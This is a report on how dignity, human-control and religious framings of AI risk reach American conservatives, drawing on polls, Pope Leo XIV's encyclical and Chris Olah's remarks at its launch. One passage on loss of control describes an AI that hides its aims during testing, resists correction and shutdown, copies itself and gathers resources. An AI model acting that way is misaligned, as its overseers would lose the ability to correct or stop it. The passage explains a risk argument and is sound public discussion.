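# Human dignity, human control and religious framings of AI risk for conservative audiences

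## The audiences, the framings and what would count as evidence

Campaigners who want artificial intelligence (AI) restrained have mostly argued the way researchers do, citing estimates of the chance of catastrophe, results of tests on AI models and open letters from scientists. In the United States, a second kind of argument has developed, aimed largely at conservatives and religious believers. It appeals to human dignity, the belief that people should stay in charge of their machines, and faith. Pope Leo XIV has written an encyclical (a formal teaching letter) about AI, evangelical leaders have issued statements, and Republican politicians have attacked AI companies in speeches and bills. Much of this is done in the hope that such language will move religious and traditionalist voters more than talk of risk does. It is hard to check whether it does, partly because many of those voters were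 already worried about AI.

### Four ways to describe one danger

A framing presents an issue through one set of values or concerns instead of another, and the facts can stay the same. Suppose a company is building an AI system that its own engineers may be unable to stop. Here are four invented sentences about it.

| Framing | What carries the argument | Sample sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Technocratic risk language | Probabilities, catastrophic scenarios, model testing, expert authority | "Experts put the chance of losing control of this system at one in ten, so independent laboratories should test it before release." |
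| Dignity framing | The worth of the human person, whatever else AI does | "No company has the right to build a machine that treats human beings as obstacles." |
| Human-control framing | The right and duty of people to decide, oversee and stop what machines do | "People must make the decisions that matter, and someone must always be able to switch the machine off." |
| Religious framing | Duties to God, scripture or the teaching of a church | "God gave men and women charge of the earth, and they may not hand that charge to a machine." |

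The framings overlap. Jews and Christians commonly ground human dignity in the image of God (*imago Dei*), the teaching that God made humans in his likeness and so gave them a worth no machine can have, but an atheist can accept the dignity sentence and reject the religious one. The human-control sentence is closest to technocratic language, since safety engineers also want an off switch. But its justification is that people ought to govern themselves, which would hold even if the chance of disaster were tiny.

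Working politicians mix all of these. WORLD's *The right's looming war over AI*, an opinion piece in a Christian magazine, describes the September 2025 National Conservatism Conference, an annual gathering of the nationalist right. Rachel Bovard, one of the organisers, said that "Conservatism is about human dignity and human flourishing" and ruled out any conservative form of transhumanism, the aim of altering or surpassing human nature by technology. Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri warned that AI "threatens the common man's liberty". The psychologist Geoffrey Miller accused the people who build AI of betraying the human species and their country, and called them "apostates to our faith". If a line like Miller's persuades a listener, nobody can tell whether the appeal to species, nation or faith persuaded them.

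Two further terms describe how such language might persuade. Moral reframing means arguing for a position by appealing to values the audience already holds. For example, a speaker might still call for a law requiring an off switch but give a different reason for it. The messenger effect is the change in a message's persuasiveness when the audience knows who said it. Humans First, a group that organises conservatives against AI companies, is counting on this effect. Its chair, Amy Kremer, helped organise the rally that preceded the attack on the Capitol on January 6, 2021, and Transformer's *The Jan 6 organizer getting conservatives riled up about AI* presents that history as the reason her loyalty to President Trump is hard to question. A voter might accept a warning from Kremer that they would dismiss from a professor.

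### The audiences

Five groups come up repeatedly as targets for this kind of message. Polls rarely sort Republican voters into exactly these five, so the shares below are rough estimates based on each group's size and how it usually votes.

White evangelicals are by far the largest of these audiences. They are white Protestants who stress personal conversion and the authority of the Bible. Pollsters usually identify them by asking people whether they call themselves evangelical or born-again. They made up about 17% of registered voters in a national survey by the Marist Poll (2026). About eight in ten have voted Republican in recent presidential elections, and Republicans are about half of all voters, so white evangelicals would be a little over a quarter of the Republican electorate.

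White Catholics make up perhaps one in seven Republican voters. This figure only approximates the share who are conservative Catholics, because it includes moderates and leaves out conservative Hispanic Catholics. Latter-day Saints (Mormons) are about 2% of American adults and perhaps 3% of Republican voters. Orthodox Jews are well under 1%. Polls have no standard category for secular traditionalists, meaning people who defend inherited customs, family and nation without much religious belief, so any number for them would be a guess. By these estimates, more than half of Republican voters, including many white Protestants who are not evangelical, fall outside the four religious groups.

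The groups recognise different authorities. A papal letter has authority for Catholics but not for Baptists, who will want to see the argument in scripture. Latter-day Saints follow their own church's president, and Orthodox Jews follow rabbinic law. A secular traditionalist may like the conclusion but find the theology irrelevant.

They also differ over Trump and Pope Leo, the two most prominent men in the dispute. In a May 2026 poll by the Public Religion Research Institute, 67% of white evangelicals viewed Trump favourably and 41% viewed Leo favourably (PRRI, 2026). Among white Catholics, the figures were 46% for Trump and 75% for Leo. Latter-day Saints were nearly even, at 44% and 47%. Among all Jews, the figures were 31% and 66%, but the Orthodox, a small minority, are far more Republican than the rest. Republicans were 79% favourable to Trump and 47% to Leo. Each group would therefore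 bring different sympathies to a message that carries the pope's name or seems to cross the president. Trump's job approval varied in a similar way in early 2026. White evangelicals were the only large religious group in which a clear majority approved, at 69%, compared with 52% of white Catholics, according to Pew Research Center figures reported in Catholic World Report's *Catholics' support for Trump's agenda has not changed, Pew report says* (2026).

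Being religious also doesn't mean being hostile to AI. Barna, a firm that studies American Christianity, found that practising Christians use AI more often than most Americans, at home and at work, and that nearly half of them would trust it with their spiritual growth.

### A divided right

All these voters hear two messages from their own side. Trump has resisted calls to slow AI development because he says China would gain an advantage, as Ortutay and Sanders reported for the Associated Press in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026). Several investors in or close to the administration, including Marc Andreessen and David Sacks, are accelerationists, who think companies should build AI as fast as possible with few legal limits. Populists such as Hawley and the broadcaster Steve Bannon openly distrust those companies, and the two camps have fought over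 preemption, a federal law or order that would stop states from regulating AI themselves. On the day Hawley addressed the National Conservatism Conference, the heads of the largest technology firms were dining with the president a few blocks away. The administration's position has shifted somewhat since then. Transformer reported in the summer of 2026 that Sacks had moved back to an advisory role and that the administration had put export controls on models it saw as dangerous. Ordinary Republicans are not firmly in either camp. They trust businesses to use AI responsibly more than other political groups do, but *Americans Cool Toward AI* (Gallup, 2026) found that the share with at least some trust fell from 41% to 35% in a year. Only about half of Republicans think their own party is better equipped than the Democrats to handle AI.

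### How worried Republicans already are

Pollsters have compared Republicans and Democrats on AI many times since mid-2025. Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* gives the broadest measure of worry. *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence*, by Eom, Mackey and colleagues (2026) at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, reports how risky people think AI will be for society. YouGov (2026) and AP-NORC, a joint polling centre of the Associated Press and the University of Chicago, asked about the speed of development. Labow (2026) reports the AP-NORC results in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) and Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* give figures on regulation by party. Pew, AP-NORC and Annenberg drew random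 samples. YouGov, the Wisconsin team and Rutgers surveyed people who had volunteered for online surveys, so their figures are somewhat less reliable.

| Fieldwork | Answer | Democrats | Republicans | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 51% | 50% | Pew Research Center |
| October 2025 | AI is risky for society (top two of five answers) | 49% | 47% | Eom and colleagues |
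| May–June 2026 | AI is advancing too quickly | 71% | 66% | YouGov |
| June–July 2026 | AI will affect the US negatively over ten years | 41% | 36% | Annenberg Public Policy Center |
| June–July 2026 | Government has done too little to regulate AI | 80% | 58% | Annenberg Public Policy Center |
| July 2026 | AI should be strictly regulated | 62% | 57% | Rutgers |
| September 2026 | AI is developing too fast | 76% | 54% | Labow |

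The parties are within about five points of each other on general worry about AI. The large gaps, of 22 points each, are on the government's record and, in the latest poll, on speed. The gap on the government's record probably has a partisan cause. Annenberg asked people to judge what the government *has done*, which in 2026 means judging the Trump administration, while Rutgers asked what kind of regulation they want and found the parties nearly together. Republicans also seem more at ease with AI now that their party holds power. In the Rutgers surveys, the share of Republicans confident that AI will act in the public interest rose from 45% in late 2024 to 56% in August 2026, while the Democratic share fell from 56% to 44%. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) reports a similar reversal between the parties on whether the government can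 regulate AI effectively.

The gap between polls on the speed of AI is harder to interpret. Two-thirds of Republicans told YouGov in late spring that AI was moving too quickly, but barely half told AP-NORC so in September. Republicans may have become less concerned over the summer, or the difference may come from the pollsters' panels and wording. Two polls are not enough to tell which.

Agreement that humans should control AI is nearly complete before anyone argues for it. About eight in ten adults told AP-NORC that keeping AI under human control should be an extremely or very important priority for the government, with similar shares in both parties. Fewer than one in ten would let AI make the final decision, unsupervised, on hiring, loans, parole or priority for a medical procedure, according to Rutgers. But the Foundation for American Innovation's *Americans want to feel in control of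 AI* reports that when voters had to choose, they leaned towards fearing AI disrupting the economy more than AI falling out of human control.

There is much less data by religion. Lifeway Research's *Protestant Churchgoer Views On Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that in September 2025, 67% of Protestant churchgoers with evangelical beliefs were concerned about AI's influence on Christianity, compared with 55% of other Protestant churchgoers. But a person could have that concern without wanting any law on AI. A small study for the website Clearer Thinking, Travis M.'s *Study Report*, is more relevant. It surveyed 403 Americans in October 2025 on how concerned they were about 16 possible harms, from fake videos to superintelligence (AI that outperforms humans at nearly everything), and averaged the answers. Neither religiosity nor conservatism predicted the average. Describing oneself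 as spiritual predicted it very slightly, and all the personal traits together explained only 8% of the variation. With 403 people recruited online, the study could easily have missed a modest difference, and it had far too few Latter-day Saints or Orthodox Jews to describe either group.

Many Americans share the concerns behind the dignity argument, but far fewer think creating AI is inherently wrong. Eom and colleagues found that 64% of Americans at least somewhat agreed that AI will make it too difficult to say what is human and what is not, and 59% that it will cross boundaries that should never be crossed. Only about 27% agreed that creating AI is wrong whatever its benefits.

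Much of this concern predates the recent campaigns. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026), published for Pew, reports a yearly series in which the share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI rose from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023. The share has barely changed since, and was 52% again in June 2026. The flat national figure could hide changes among religious voters, but it gives no sign that new language has raised concern among the public as a whole.

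So a high level of agreement with a message is weak evidence that it persuades people. Suppose a campaign group shows Republicans a statement that humans must stay in control of AI, and 80% agree. About 80% would have agreed anyway. The statement may be popular, and a politician may be wise to use it, even if it hasn't changed anyone's mind.

### Four grades of evidence

The weakest grade of evidence is agreement with a statement. It shows where people stand, or at least how they respond to wording that a sponsor has often chosen to please them, but it cannot show that a framing changed anyone's views.

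A randomised comparison of messages can estimate the effect of wording. The experimenter randomly assigns people to read different messages, then asks everyone the same question. Because chance decides who reads what, the groups should be alike in other respects, so a difference in their answers can be attributed to the wording, within a margin of error. A test of dignity against risk needs one group to read a dignity message, another to read a technocratic message with the same demand, and a third to read nothing, as a baseline. With 1,000 Republicans split between two messages, the margin of error on the difference is about six points. Perhaps 270 of them would be white evangelicals, for whom the margin is about twelve points, larger than the effect most single messages could be expected to have. Even a clean result only measures how people answer minutes after reading a message once, with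 no opposing reply.

The third grade of evidence is a test that varies the named speaker. People read identical words, randomly attributed to the pope, an ally of Trump, a scientist or nobody. Without this step, if a message from the pope succeeds, researchers can't tell whether the wording or the speaker was responsible. The best design gives each speaker both a dignity message and a technocratic one, since a scientist quoting Genesis may do worse than a scientist quoting test results.

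The fourth kind of evidence is conduct, such as voting, passing laws, donating and organising. Conduct takes effort or money, so it is the best sign that an opinion matters to those who hold it. It is a poor guide to why they acted, and a randomised test is better for that. In Annenberg Public Policy Center surveys, the share of Republicans opposed to new data centres (the buildings that house AI computers) in their area rose from 39% to 54% between early spring and summer 2026, while the share expecting AI to harm the country went from 38% to 36%. Republicans who protest against a data centre may therefore be acting on other concerns, such as their electricity bills.

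## What Pope Leo XIV's encyclical says about AI

The best-known religious argument about AI comes from Pope Leo XIV, who presented his first encyclical at the Vatican on May 25, 2026. *Magnifica humanitas* ("magnificent humanity") is about safeguarding the human person in the time of artificial intelligence, but its roughly 42,000 words cover more than AI. *Pope Leo calls to 'disarm' AI in major document* (McLellan, 2026) describes it as a statement of the Church's position on a wide range of contemporary crises, including war. Robert Barron, an American bishop with a large online following, wrote for Fox News that he feared people would remember it only as the "AI encyclical", much as they remember Paul VI's *Humanae vitae* only for birth control.

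### How much authority the letter has

A pope uses an encyclical to teach the whole Church, and recent popes have often addressed non-Catholics too. It is one of the most authoritative forms of papal teaching, but Catholics do not normally regard it as infallible. Popes very rarely claim infallibility, and the last to do so was Pius XII in 1950, on a doctrine about the Virgin Mary. The Second Vatican Council asked Catholics in 1964 to give "religious submission of mind and will" to what a pope teaches, even when he does not claim infallibility.

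Theologians also distinguish moral principles from practical judgements. Catholics are not free to deny the principle that every person has equal dignity. Whether a particular treaty would protect that dignity is a practical judgement, and Catholics may disagree with the pope about it if they have taken his view seriously. American conservatives have long used this freedom on economic questions. In 1961 the magazine *National Review* greeted John XXIII's encyclical *Mater et magistra* ("Mother and Teacher") with the joke "Mater sí, magistra no". A Catholic Republican could likewise accept what Leo teaches about the person and reject what he wants governments to do.

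### From factories to AI

Leo XIV signed the encyclical on May 15, 2026, exactly 135 years after Leo XIII signed *Rerum novarum*, a letter on the condition of industrial workers. Leo XIII defended private property against the socialists. He also taught that employers owed workers a living wage, that workers could form associations and that the state had a duty to protect the poor. Later popes built on this letter, and the resulting doctrine on work, property, power and the common good is known as Catholic social teaching.

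Two of its ideas apply directly to AI. One is subsidiarity, the principle that a large institution shouldn't take over what a family, parish or town can do for itself. It counts equally against letting a distant company's software or a distant ministry make a school's decisions. The other is John Paul II's argument in *Laborem exercens* (1981) that work gets its dignity chiefly from the person doing it. By that standard, warehouse workers lose something when new software reduces them to following instructions from a headset. This holds even if the software doubles output and leaves wages unchanged, which an economist might see only as a gain.

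The Church's first long treatment of AI, *Antiqua et Nova* (2025), appeared under Leo's predecessor, Francis. It is a note on the relationship between artificial and human intelligence. Two Vatican departments issued it, and Francis approved it on January 14, 2025, according to *Morality of AI depends on human choices, Vatican says in new document*, on the website of the American bishops' conference (USCCB). A note of this kind ranks well below an encyclical.

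The note's central claim is that AI performs tasks but does not think (paragraph 12). It describes human intelligence as belonging to a creature who has a body, lives among other people and can seek truth and God. In *AI*, an article for the Vatican newspaper, Tornielli (2025) concluded that the name "artificial intelligence" is misleading. The Vatican departments also warned against valuing people by the work they can perform, since their worth comes from being made in God's image (paragraph 34). They said that putting something humans have made in God's place is idolatry (paragraph 105). CAPP-USA's *Antiqua et Nova*, a summary by an American group that promotes Catholic social teaching, calls this perhaps the most urgent warning in the note and connects it with some technologists' hope that AI will surpass human abilities.

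Two days after his election in May 2025, Leo told the cardinals that he had chosen his name partly because of Leo XIII, and that AI was another industrial revolution with new challenges for "human dignity, justice and labour". In June he told a conference on AI in Rome that access to data, however extensive, should not be confused with intelligence, and he expressed particular concern for children.

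That November he wrote to the Builders AI Forum, a meeting in Rome of people who develop AI, fund it or study its ethics. He told them that technological innovation "can be a form of participation in the divine act of ...", and so every design choice has moral weight, because it "expresses a vision of humanity". He asked them to make moral discernment a basic part of their work and to develop systems that reflect justice, solidarity and reverence for life. In the encyclical he also calls on governments to act.

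### The argument of the encyclical

Leo begins from the claim that technology is not neutral. Before anyone uses an AI system, someone has decided what it should aim at, which data it should learn from and whose interests it should serve, so it can do harm even when its users follow the instructions exactly. In his address at the launch, which appears in the Holy See Press Office's *Presentation of the Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026), Leo spoke of algorithms that can deny people medical care, a job or security because the data behind them is "tainted by prejudice and injustice".

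He then turns to two building projects in the Bible. In the Genesis story of Babel, a people with one language try to build a tower to heaven and make a name for themselves, and God scatters them. Nehemiah, an official at the Persian court, goes back to Jerusalem and organises its inhabitants to rebuild the ruined walls, many of them working on the stretch nearest their own houses. The projects differ in who takes part and for what purpose, so the contrast leaves room for building AI. "Let's not fear artificial intelligence," Leo said at the launch, as long as people "constantly keep the question of the human in play". He compared the task to rebuilding after the 2017 floods in Peru, where he had been a missionary. He said he learned there that rebuilding also means repairing bonds and restoring trust, and that nobody does it alone.

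Leo's argument about dignity centres on why a person is more than any achievement, data profile or simulation. He said in the address that no one "can be reduced to productivity, to cognitive performance ...". Each person has freedom, an inner life and a calling to love and worship "that no machine can replace or block".

This matters because much discussion of AI compares people with machines. If a person's worth depended on performance, a machine that outperformed everyone would be worth more than anyone, and a newborn or a man with dementia would be worth very little. Someone who believes that worth comes from God can accept that superintelligence may arrive and still deny that it would lower any human being's worth. The same reasoning applies to data and simulation. A data profile may predict what a woman will do next week, but she remains free to do something else. A chatbot may produce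 the words of a loving friend without anyone there to love her. An unbeliever would need another reason to think all people have equal worth.

Leo then turns from the person to power. Religion News Service's report on the launch, *In his first encyclical, Pope Leo XIV says AI must serve humanity* (2026), emphasises his criticism of large technology companies and his warning that AI could widen inequality and weaken democracy. USCCB's *In first encyclical, Pope Leo urges world to 'disarm' AI*, a Catholic News Service report, likewise lists the concentration of power among his main concerns. The problem he sees would remain even if the companies' products worked perfectly, because a few firms would still be making decisions for billions of people who had no say in them.

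Leo XIV treats AI as a new industrial revolution and bases most of his argument about work on the parallel with 1891. Leo XIII had seen uprooted families and new kinds of poverty behind the growth of industry. According to Gulf Today's *No AI algorithm can make war morally acceptable, says Pope Leo* (2026), an Agence France-Presse report, Leo XIV warns of "new forms of slavery" behind the rise of AI. So his concern extends to the workers whose labour makes the technology possible, as well as those whose jobs it may replace.

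Leo told his audience that he had listened to parents and teachers who were "deeply concerned for the future of younger generations". He worries that AI will weaken human relationships and critical thinking, which children are only beginning to develop. He raised these concerns in a January 2026 message on communications, which also warned of chatbots built to seem affectionate.

The passages on war are the most politically charged. Leo holds that no algorithm can make war morally acceptable. Gulf Today also reported that he calls just war theory "outdated". That theory, a Christian tradition going back to Augustine, sets conditions under which a war may be justified, and the Trump administration had recently appealed to it. The Vatican note had already repeated Francis's demand that no machine should ever choose to take a human life (paragraph 100).

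Leo also rejects transhumanism because he believes human worth does not depend on ability. On this view, an implant or an edited gene cannot make anyone worth more, and a person without enhancements is not a lesser human. Medicine that restores a blind woman's sight is different because it treats her as someone who already has full worth and needs help.

The encyclical therefore calls for people to "disarm" AI. At the launch, Leo acknowledged that the word was strong and said he had chosen it to attract attention. He said AI must be "freed from logics that turn it into an instrument of domination, exclusion and death". He compared it with nuclear technology, where the Church wants the world to give up the weapons and use the energy for everyone's benefit. Religion News Service described the appeal as a call to remove AI from military and economic interests.

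The comparison with disarmament is clearest for weapons. Governments can count and dismantle warheads, but there's no obvious way to do the same with a commercial motive, and the same AI model may help both a doctor and a bank's debt collectors. In the address, Leo named no particular law or treaty and said the Church does not "possess technical answers". Supporters can use the word "disarm" as a general direction and a memorable slogan, but legislators would have to decide what it requires.

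### Human control and systems that might escape it

Leo says that people must be able to govern the systems they build. He told the launch audience of troubling reports about increasingly autonomous weapons that were "practically beyond any human reach to govern them effectively". He also says that someone with a conscience must make the decisions that matter, and that decisions about technology "must never be separated from conscience and responsibility". He wanted "public control" over every great technical power, which a company's own safety team could not provide.

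AI safety researchers usually mean something narrower by loss of control. The *International AI Safety Report* of January 2025, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, used the term for scenarios in which AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. The standard argument is that developers train a system to pursue goals but can't fully check which goals it has learned. If those goals differ from the intended ones, the system will achieve them better by staying switched on and keeping people from correcting it. A system of modest ability would fail at this, but a very capable one might hide its aims during testing, copy itself to other computers or acquire enough resources that nobody could stop it.

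In paragraph 101 of its note, the Vatican reported that some AI researchers see an "existential risk" to entire regions or to humanity itself, and said that the danger demands serious attention. But it raised this risk in a discussion of war, moving from machines that kill on their own to machines capable of large-scale destruction. Leo was also talking about weapons when he described technology slipping out of human reach at the launch of his encyclical.

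Leo and the researchers agree that the builders of AI do not fully understand it, that other people should have a say, and that good intentions are not enough. They differ over what counts as losing control, as two hypothetical cases show. In the first, a hospital chain lets a program decide which patients get intensive care. The program does exactly what the managers want, and they can switch it off at any time. A safety researcher would see no loss of control, but by Leo's standard this is a serious failure, because no human conscience weighed the decision about each patient. In the second, a generous and scrupulous company builds a superintelligent system to cure diseases, then finds that no one can stop it. The researchers' argument addresses exactly this kind of case, while Leo's criticism of greed and domination hardly applies to the company.

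Calling AI a tool is also in some tension with fearing that it will escape human control. The Vatican note describes AI, like any tool, as an extension of human power, and tools do not usually resist the people who use them. The two ideas are compatible, since a wildfire can get out of control without thinking. But a reader who remembers only that AI is a mere machine may conclude that it can't escape, and would then be harder to persuade of the safety argument than before.

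Like other arguments for human control, Leo's doesn't depend on a forecast, which makes it useful to campaigners. The hospital's program would be wrong today, even if superintelligence never arrived. But his argument is less useful for deciding how to test a powerful model or when to stop training one.

### The AI company at the launch

Leo was the first pope to present an encyclical himself, a task popes usually leave to cardinals, according to the National Catholic Reporter (2026). He shared the platform with Christopher Olah, a 33-year-old atheist who co-founded Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models. Olah leads the company's research on what happens inside such models.

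In the first part of his speech, published as *Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah's remarks on Pope Leo XIV's encyclical*, Olah (2026) said that every leading AI company, including Anthropic, works under incentives "that can sometimes conflict with doing the right thing". He listed commercial pressure, the race to stay at the front of research, geopolitics, pride and ambition. For that reason, he said, the world needs critics who do not share those incentives and will tell the companies when they are failing. He also said that engineers understand an aeroplane because they designed every part, whereas they grow AI models from an enormous stock of human writing and speech, and the resulting models remain partly mysterious to the people who train them. He credited Leo with the same observation.

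Olah then put three questions to the Church. How can poor countries share in the gains from AI if it displaces human labour on a very large scale and a handful of rich nations control it? What would it look like for people and families to flourish when AI is everywhere? And what are AI models? On the last question, he said his team kept finding unsettling things, including evidence of introspection and internal states that "functionally mirror joy, satisfaction, fear, grief, and unease". He did not claim to know what this meant, and asked for further discernment.

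The Church has so far leaned toward the opposite view on that last question. The Vatican denied in a 2025 note that AI thinks at all, and Leo's treatment of AI in paragraph 99 of the encyclical also contrasts with Olah's. The difference matters for the dignity framing, which depends on a clear line between persons and machines. If the public came to believe that some machines had feelings, that line would be harder to defend, at least for people who do not draw it on religious grounds. Leo did not address the point at the launch, but he thanked Olah and accepted, on the Church's behalf, his invitation "to walk together".

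Others were less pleased to see Olah there. The blog essay *The Builder at the Synod* (2026) describes critics who saw a risk that the Vatican was lending legitimacy to a corporation, or even hosting "lobbying dressed in ethical garb", and calls their concerns plausible. Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Anthropic co-founder Christopher Olah’s remarks at Pope Leo’s event* (2026) said it was unclear why Anthropic was the only company on the programme. These blog posts are thin sources, and they do not show how widespread the criticism was. But the worry is reasonable, because Olah's own account of commercial incentives also applies to his appearance. Anthropic's investors have valued it at $965 billion, and a company that sells itself as the responsible AI company benefits from appearing beside a pope, however candid its speaker is.

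His presence could also affect how Trump's supporters receive the letter. *Pope Leo presents Magnifica Humanitas* (Álvarez Cuadrado, 2026) notes that Anthropic had been in dispute with the administration because the company refused to allow certain military uses of its technology. Anyone who sided with Trump in that dispute had a reason to distrust the event before reading the encyclical.

### What suits American conservatives and what does not

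Several parts of the letter would fit in a conservative speech. Leo defends the family and worries about what machines will do to children. He rejects transhumanism, as Rachel Bovard did at the National Conservatism Conference. Above all, he grounds human worth in God, and he treats the wish to surpass human nature as a spiritual error as well as a practical danger. Evangelicals and Orthodox Jews could accept these passages without accepting the pope's authority, since they read the same stories in Genesis and Nehemiah.

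Much of the rest sounds like the American left. Leo wants governments to regulate AI, while the administration prefers few limits. He dwells on inequality, and his complaint about prejudiced data resembles what progressives have said about algorithms for years. At the launch he spoke of the "cries of the poor and the earth" and said that richer and poorer countries could build a good future only together. Conservatives who distrust international bodies will not welcome his support for multilateral rules and may ask whether China would obey them.

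Even the Nehemiah story that Leo chose has a political history. On the morning of Trump's first inauguration in 2017, the Baptist pastor Robert Jeffress preached to him about Nehemiah's wall and said that God is not against building walls. Leo seems to have anticipated this reading, as he told the audience at the encyclical's launch that the image of walls "does not legitimize closures or divisions".

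A campaigner who quotes Leo to Republicans can choose the lines on family and leave out the ones on war, but the audience may already know about those. Gulf Today's launch-day report mentioned his rejection of just war theory in its second sentence and his clash with the White House over the war in Iran in its third.

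## How American conservatives received the Pope's message

Leo published his encyclical about seven weeks into a public quarrel with President Trump, so many Republicans already had an opinion of him that had little to do with AI.

### The quarrel with Trump

The quarrel between Trump and Pope Leo began over the war with Iran. In April 2026 Trump threatened that a "whole civilization will die tonight" unless Iran's leaders opened the Strait of Hormuz. Within hours Leo called the threat "truly unacceptable", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Pope Leo XIV is popular with Pa. Democrats after feud with Trump* (2026). He also asked Americans to contact Congress and work for peace. Days later Trump wrote that Leo was "WEAK on Crime, and terrible for Foreign Policy", and claimed that the cardinals had chosen him only because Trump was president. In another post Trump said he did not want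 a pope who thought Iran could have a nuclear weapon, though ABC News (2026) pointed out that Leo had not said this.

Vice President JD Vance, who is Catholic, warned Leo to "be careful" when talking about religion. He told Fox News that the Vatican should "stick to matters of morality" and leave public policy to the president. PBS reported that Vance soon softened his position, saying he welcomed Leo's comments even when he disagreed with them. Leo said he had "no fear of the Trump administration". Leo and the administration had also clashed over immigration, and Leo spent July 4, the 250th anniversary of American independence, visiting migrants in the Mediterranean.

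On April 17–20, during the worst weeks of the quarrel, YouGov (2026) showed people three of Leo's recent remarks about peace, including one that stability does not come from mutual threats. More Republicans agreed than disagreed with each remark. But when asked whose view of the war they shared, 66% of Republicans chose Trump and Vance and 10% chose Leo. Protestants favoured Trump and Vance by 44% to 39%, while Catholics favoured Leo by 42% to 31%. The Republican answers are consistent, since someone can favour diplomacy in general and still back a particular war. But they suggest that many Republicans will approve of what Leo says until they have to choose between him and the president.

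Trump's religious supporters did object to an AI-generated picture he posted, and then deleted, of himself in robes, laying a glowing hand on a sick man. In the same poll, 49% of Republicans disliked or hated the picture and 27% liked it. Among conservatives who attend services every week, 67% disliked or hated it, compared with 48% of those who seldom or never attend. So devout conservatives may break with Trump when he seems to mock their faith, although rejecting a picture is much easier for them than rejecting a policy.

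### What Republicans think of Leo

Leo was not a partisan figure at first. AP-NORC's *Most Catholics have a favorable opinion of Pope Leo XIV* (2025) found that a month after his election, nearly half of adults didn't know enough about him to have an opinion and only 10% viewed him unfavourably. Pew Research Center's *Most U.S. Catholics view Pope Leo favorably* (2026) covers Catholics' views before and after the quarrel. Letters from Leo's *After Two Months of MAGA Attacks, Pope Leo XIV Beats Trump* gives the party figures from YouGov's late May 2026 poll. Christopher Hale, who writes the newsletter, openly campaigns for Leo and, as Lawfare notes, ran Catholic outreach for President Obama, but the figures come from YouGov.

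| Fieldwork | People surveyed | Republicans: favourable / unfavourable | Democrats: favourable / unfavourable | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | All adults | 42% / no party figure | 48% / no party figure | AP-NORC |
| August 2025 | Catholics | 84% / 6% | 89% / 2% | Pew Research Center |
| May–June 2026 | Catholics | 72% / 22% | 84% / 5% | Pew Research Center |
| May–June 2026 | Adult citizens | 42% / 39% | 79% / 6% | Letters from Leo |
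| August 2026 | Likely voters in Pennsylvania | 40% / 37% | 75% / 7% | The Philadelphia Inquirer |

About four in ten Republicans liked Leo both in 2025 and a year later. By then, nearly as many Republicans had come to dislike him, while most of the Democrats who had no opinion in 2025 now liked him. Don Levy, who supervises the Siena Research Institute's political polls, linked the Pennsylvania result to the dispute over Iran.

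Republicans who identify with Trump's "Make America Great Again" (MAGA) movement were colder towards the Pope, with 35% viewing him favourably and 48% unfavourably in late May. His net favourability (the favourable share minus the unfavourable share) had still risen since YouGov's April poll, from −27 to −13 among MAGA supporters and from −13 to +3 among Republicans as a whole. The May poll came a few days after the encyclical, but also several weeks after the angriest exchanges with Trump, so it is unclear whether the encyclical contributed to the rise.

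Catholic Republicans are the most important group here because the Pope has a claim on their obedience. Pew found that Leo's favourability among them had fallen 12 points since the previous August, but this probably has little to do with AI. It surveyed 1,848 Catholics of all parties between May 26 and June 1, so few of them could have read the Pope's 42,000-word letter, published on May 25. In the same survey, 39% of Catholic Republicans said Leo had been too critical of the Trump administration, and 32% said Trump had been too critical of Leo. PRRI's *One Year In, Pope Leo XIV Reveals Political Divides Among U.S. Catholics* puts his favourability at 67% among Catholic Republicans and 79% among Catholic Democrats. YouGov's April figure for Catholic Republicans was much worse, a net +15, but YouGov interviewed only a small group of them, at the height of Leo's quarrel with Trump.

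Catholics who go to Mass every week were the most favourable to Leo in Pew's survey, at 85%, compared with 73% among those who rarely or never go. So a campaigner could probably quote him in a parish newsletter without much risk, even in a Republican county. Quoting him to a general Republican audience would please about as many people as it annoyed.

### What people agreed with after the encyclical

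The Economist and YouGov polled 1,604 adult citizens from May 29 to June 1, in the week after the encyclical appeared. The survey included two statements from the encyclical, lightly edited and without Leo's name (exact wording in YouGov 2026). Respondents agreed, by 83% to 7%, that artificial intelligence "does not feel joy or pain" and "does not know from within ...". They also agreed, by 61% to 22%, that people can embrace AI "for alleviating suffering and unlocking new possibilities", so long as they do not abandon "the very essence of our humanity", which the statement defined as the capacity for relationship and love.

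Some press coverage made this sound more like a test of the dignity framing than it was. In *Poll*, a report for the Catholic agency OSV News, Scanlon wrote that 61% agreed AI could be used for good as long as "unique human dignity is protected", but the question did not include the word "dignity". Scanlon also gave Leo's net favourability as +37, while YouGov's published results put it at +32, with 55% favourable and 23% unfavourable. In both versions, he is 54 points ahead of Trump.

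Neither statement is a call for legislation. An accelerationist could agree with both, since the first describes what machines lack and the second permits their use. It is also unclear why 22% rejected the second, since some may have thought it too hostile to AI and others too friendly.

YouGov reported that people who like Leo and people who dislike him agreed with his statements at similar rates. Judging by the party figures, roughly half of those who dislike him are Republicans, so a large partisan split on the statements seems unlikely. This is good evidence that conservatives don't find these ideas objectionable, but it doesn't show whether the encyclical changed anyone's mind.

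In the same poll, taken after the encyclical, 65% said AI was advancing too quickly. On May 9–11, two weeks before the encyclical, 71% had said so in answer to a similar question. The wording differed and the drop is modest, but the results show no sign that Leo's letter made the public more worried.

Putting Leo's name on the statements could have moved the answers in either direction. Some Catholics would have agreed out of respect for him. Some Trump supporters would have answered as if asked whether they side with the Pope, and Democrats might have agreed more readily for the same reason. YouGov asked only about the statements without his name, so the poll can't show how large these effects would be.

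### Vance, the administration and the investors

Vance was the most favourable voice in the administration. In May 2025, before the quarrel, he told the columnist Ross Douthat that the Catholic Church could offer moral leadership on AI, which he thought the American government was "not equipped" to provide. The day after the encyclical's release, he told NBC News that he had read only "bits and pieces" of it but that it sounded "very profound", according to the Jesuit magazine America (2026). He added that moral principles never change but people must apply them differently as the world changes, according to National Catholic Register's *Vice President Vance* (2026).

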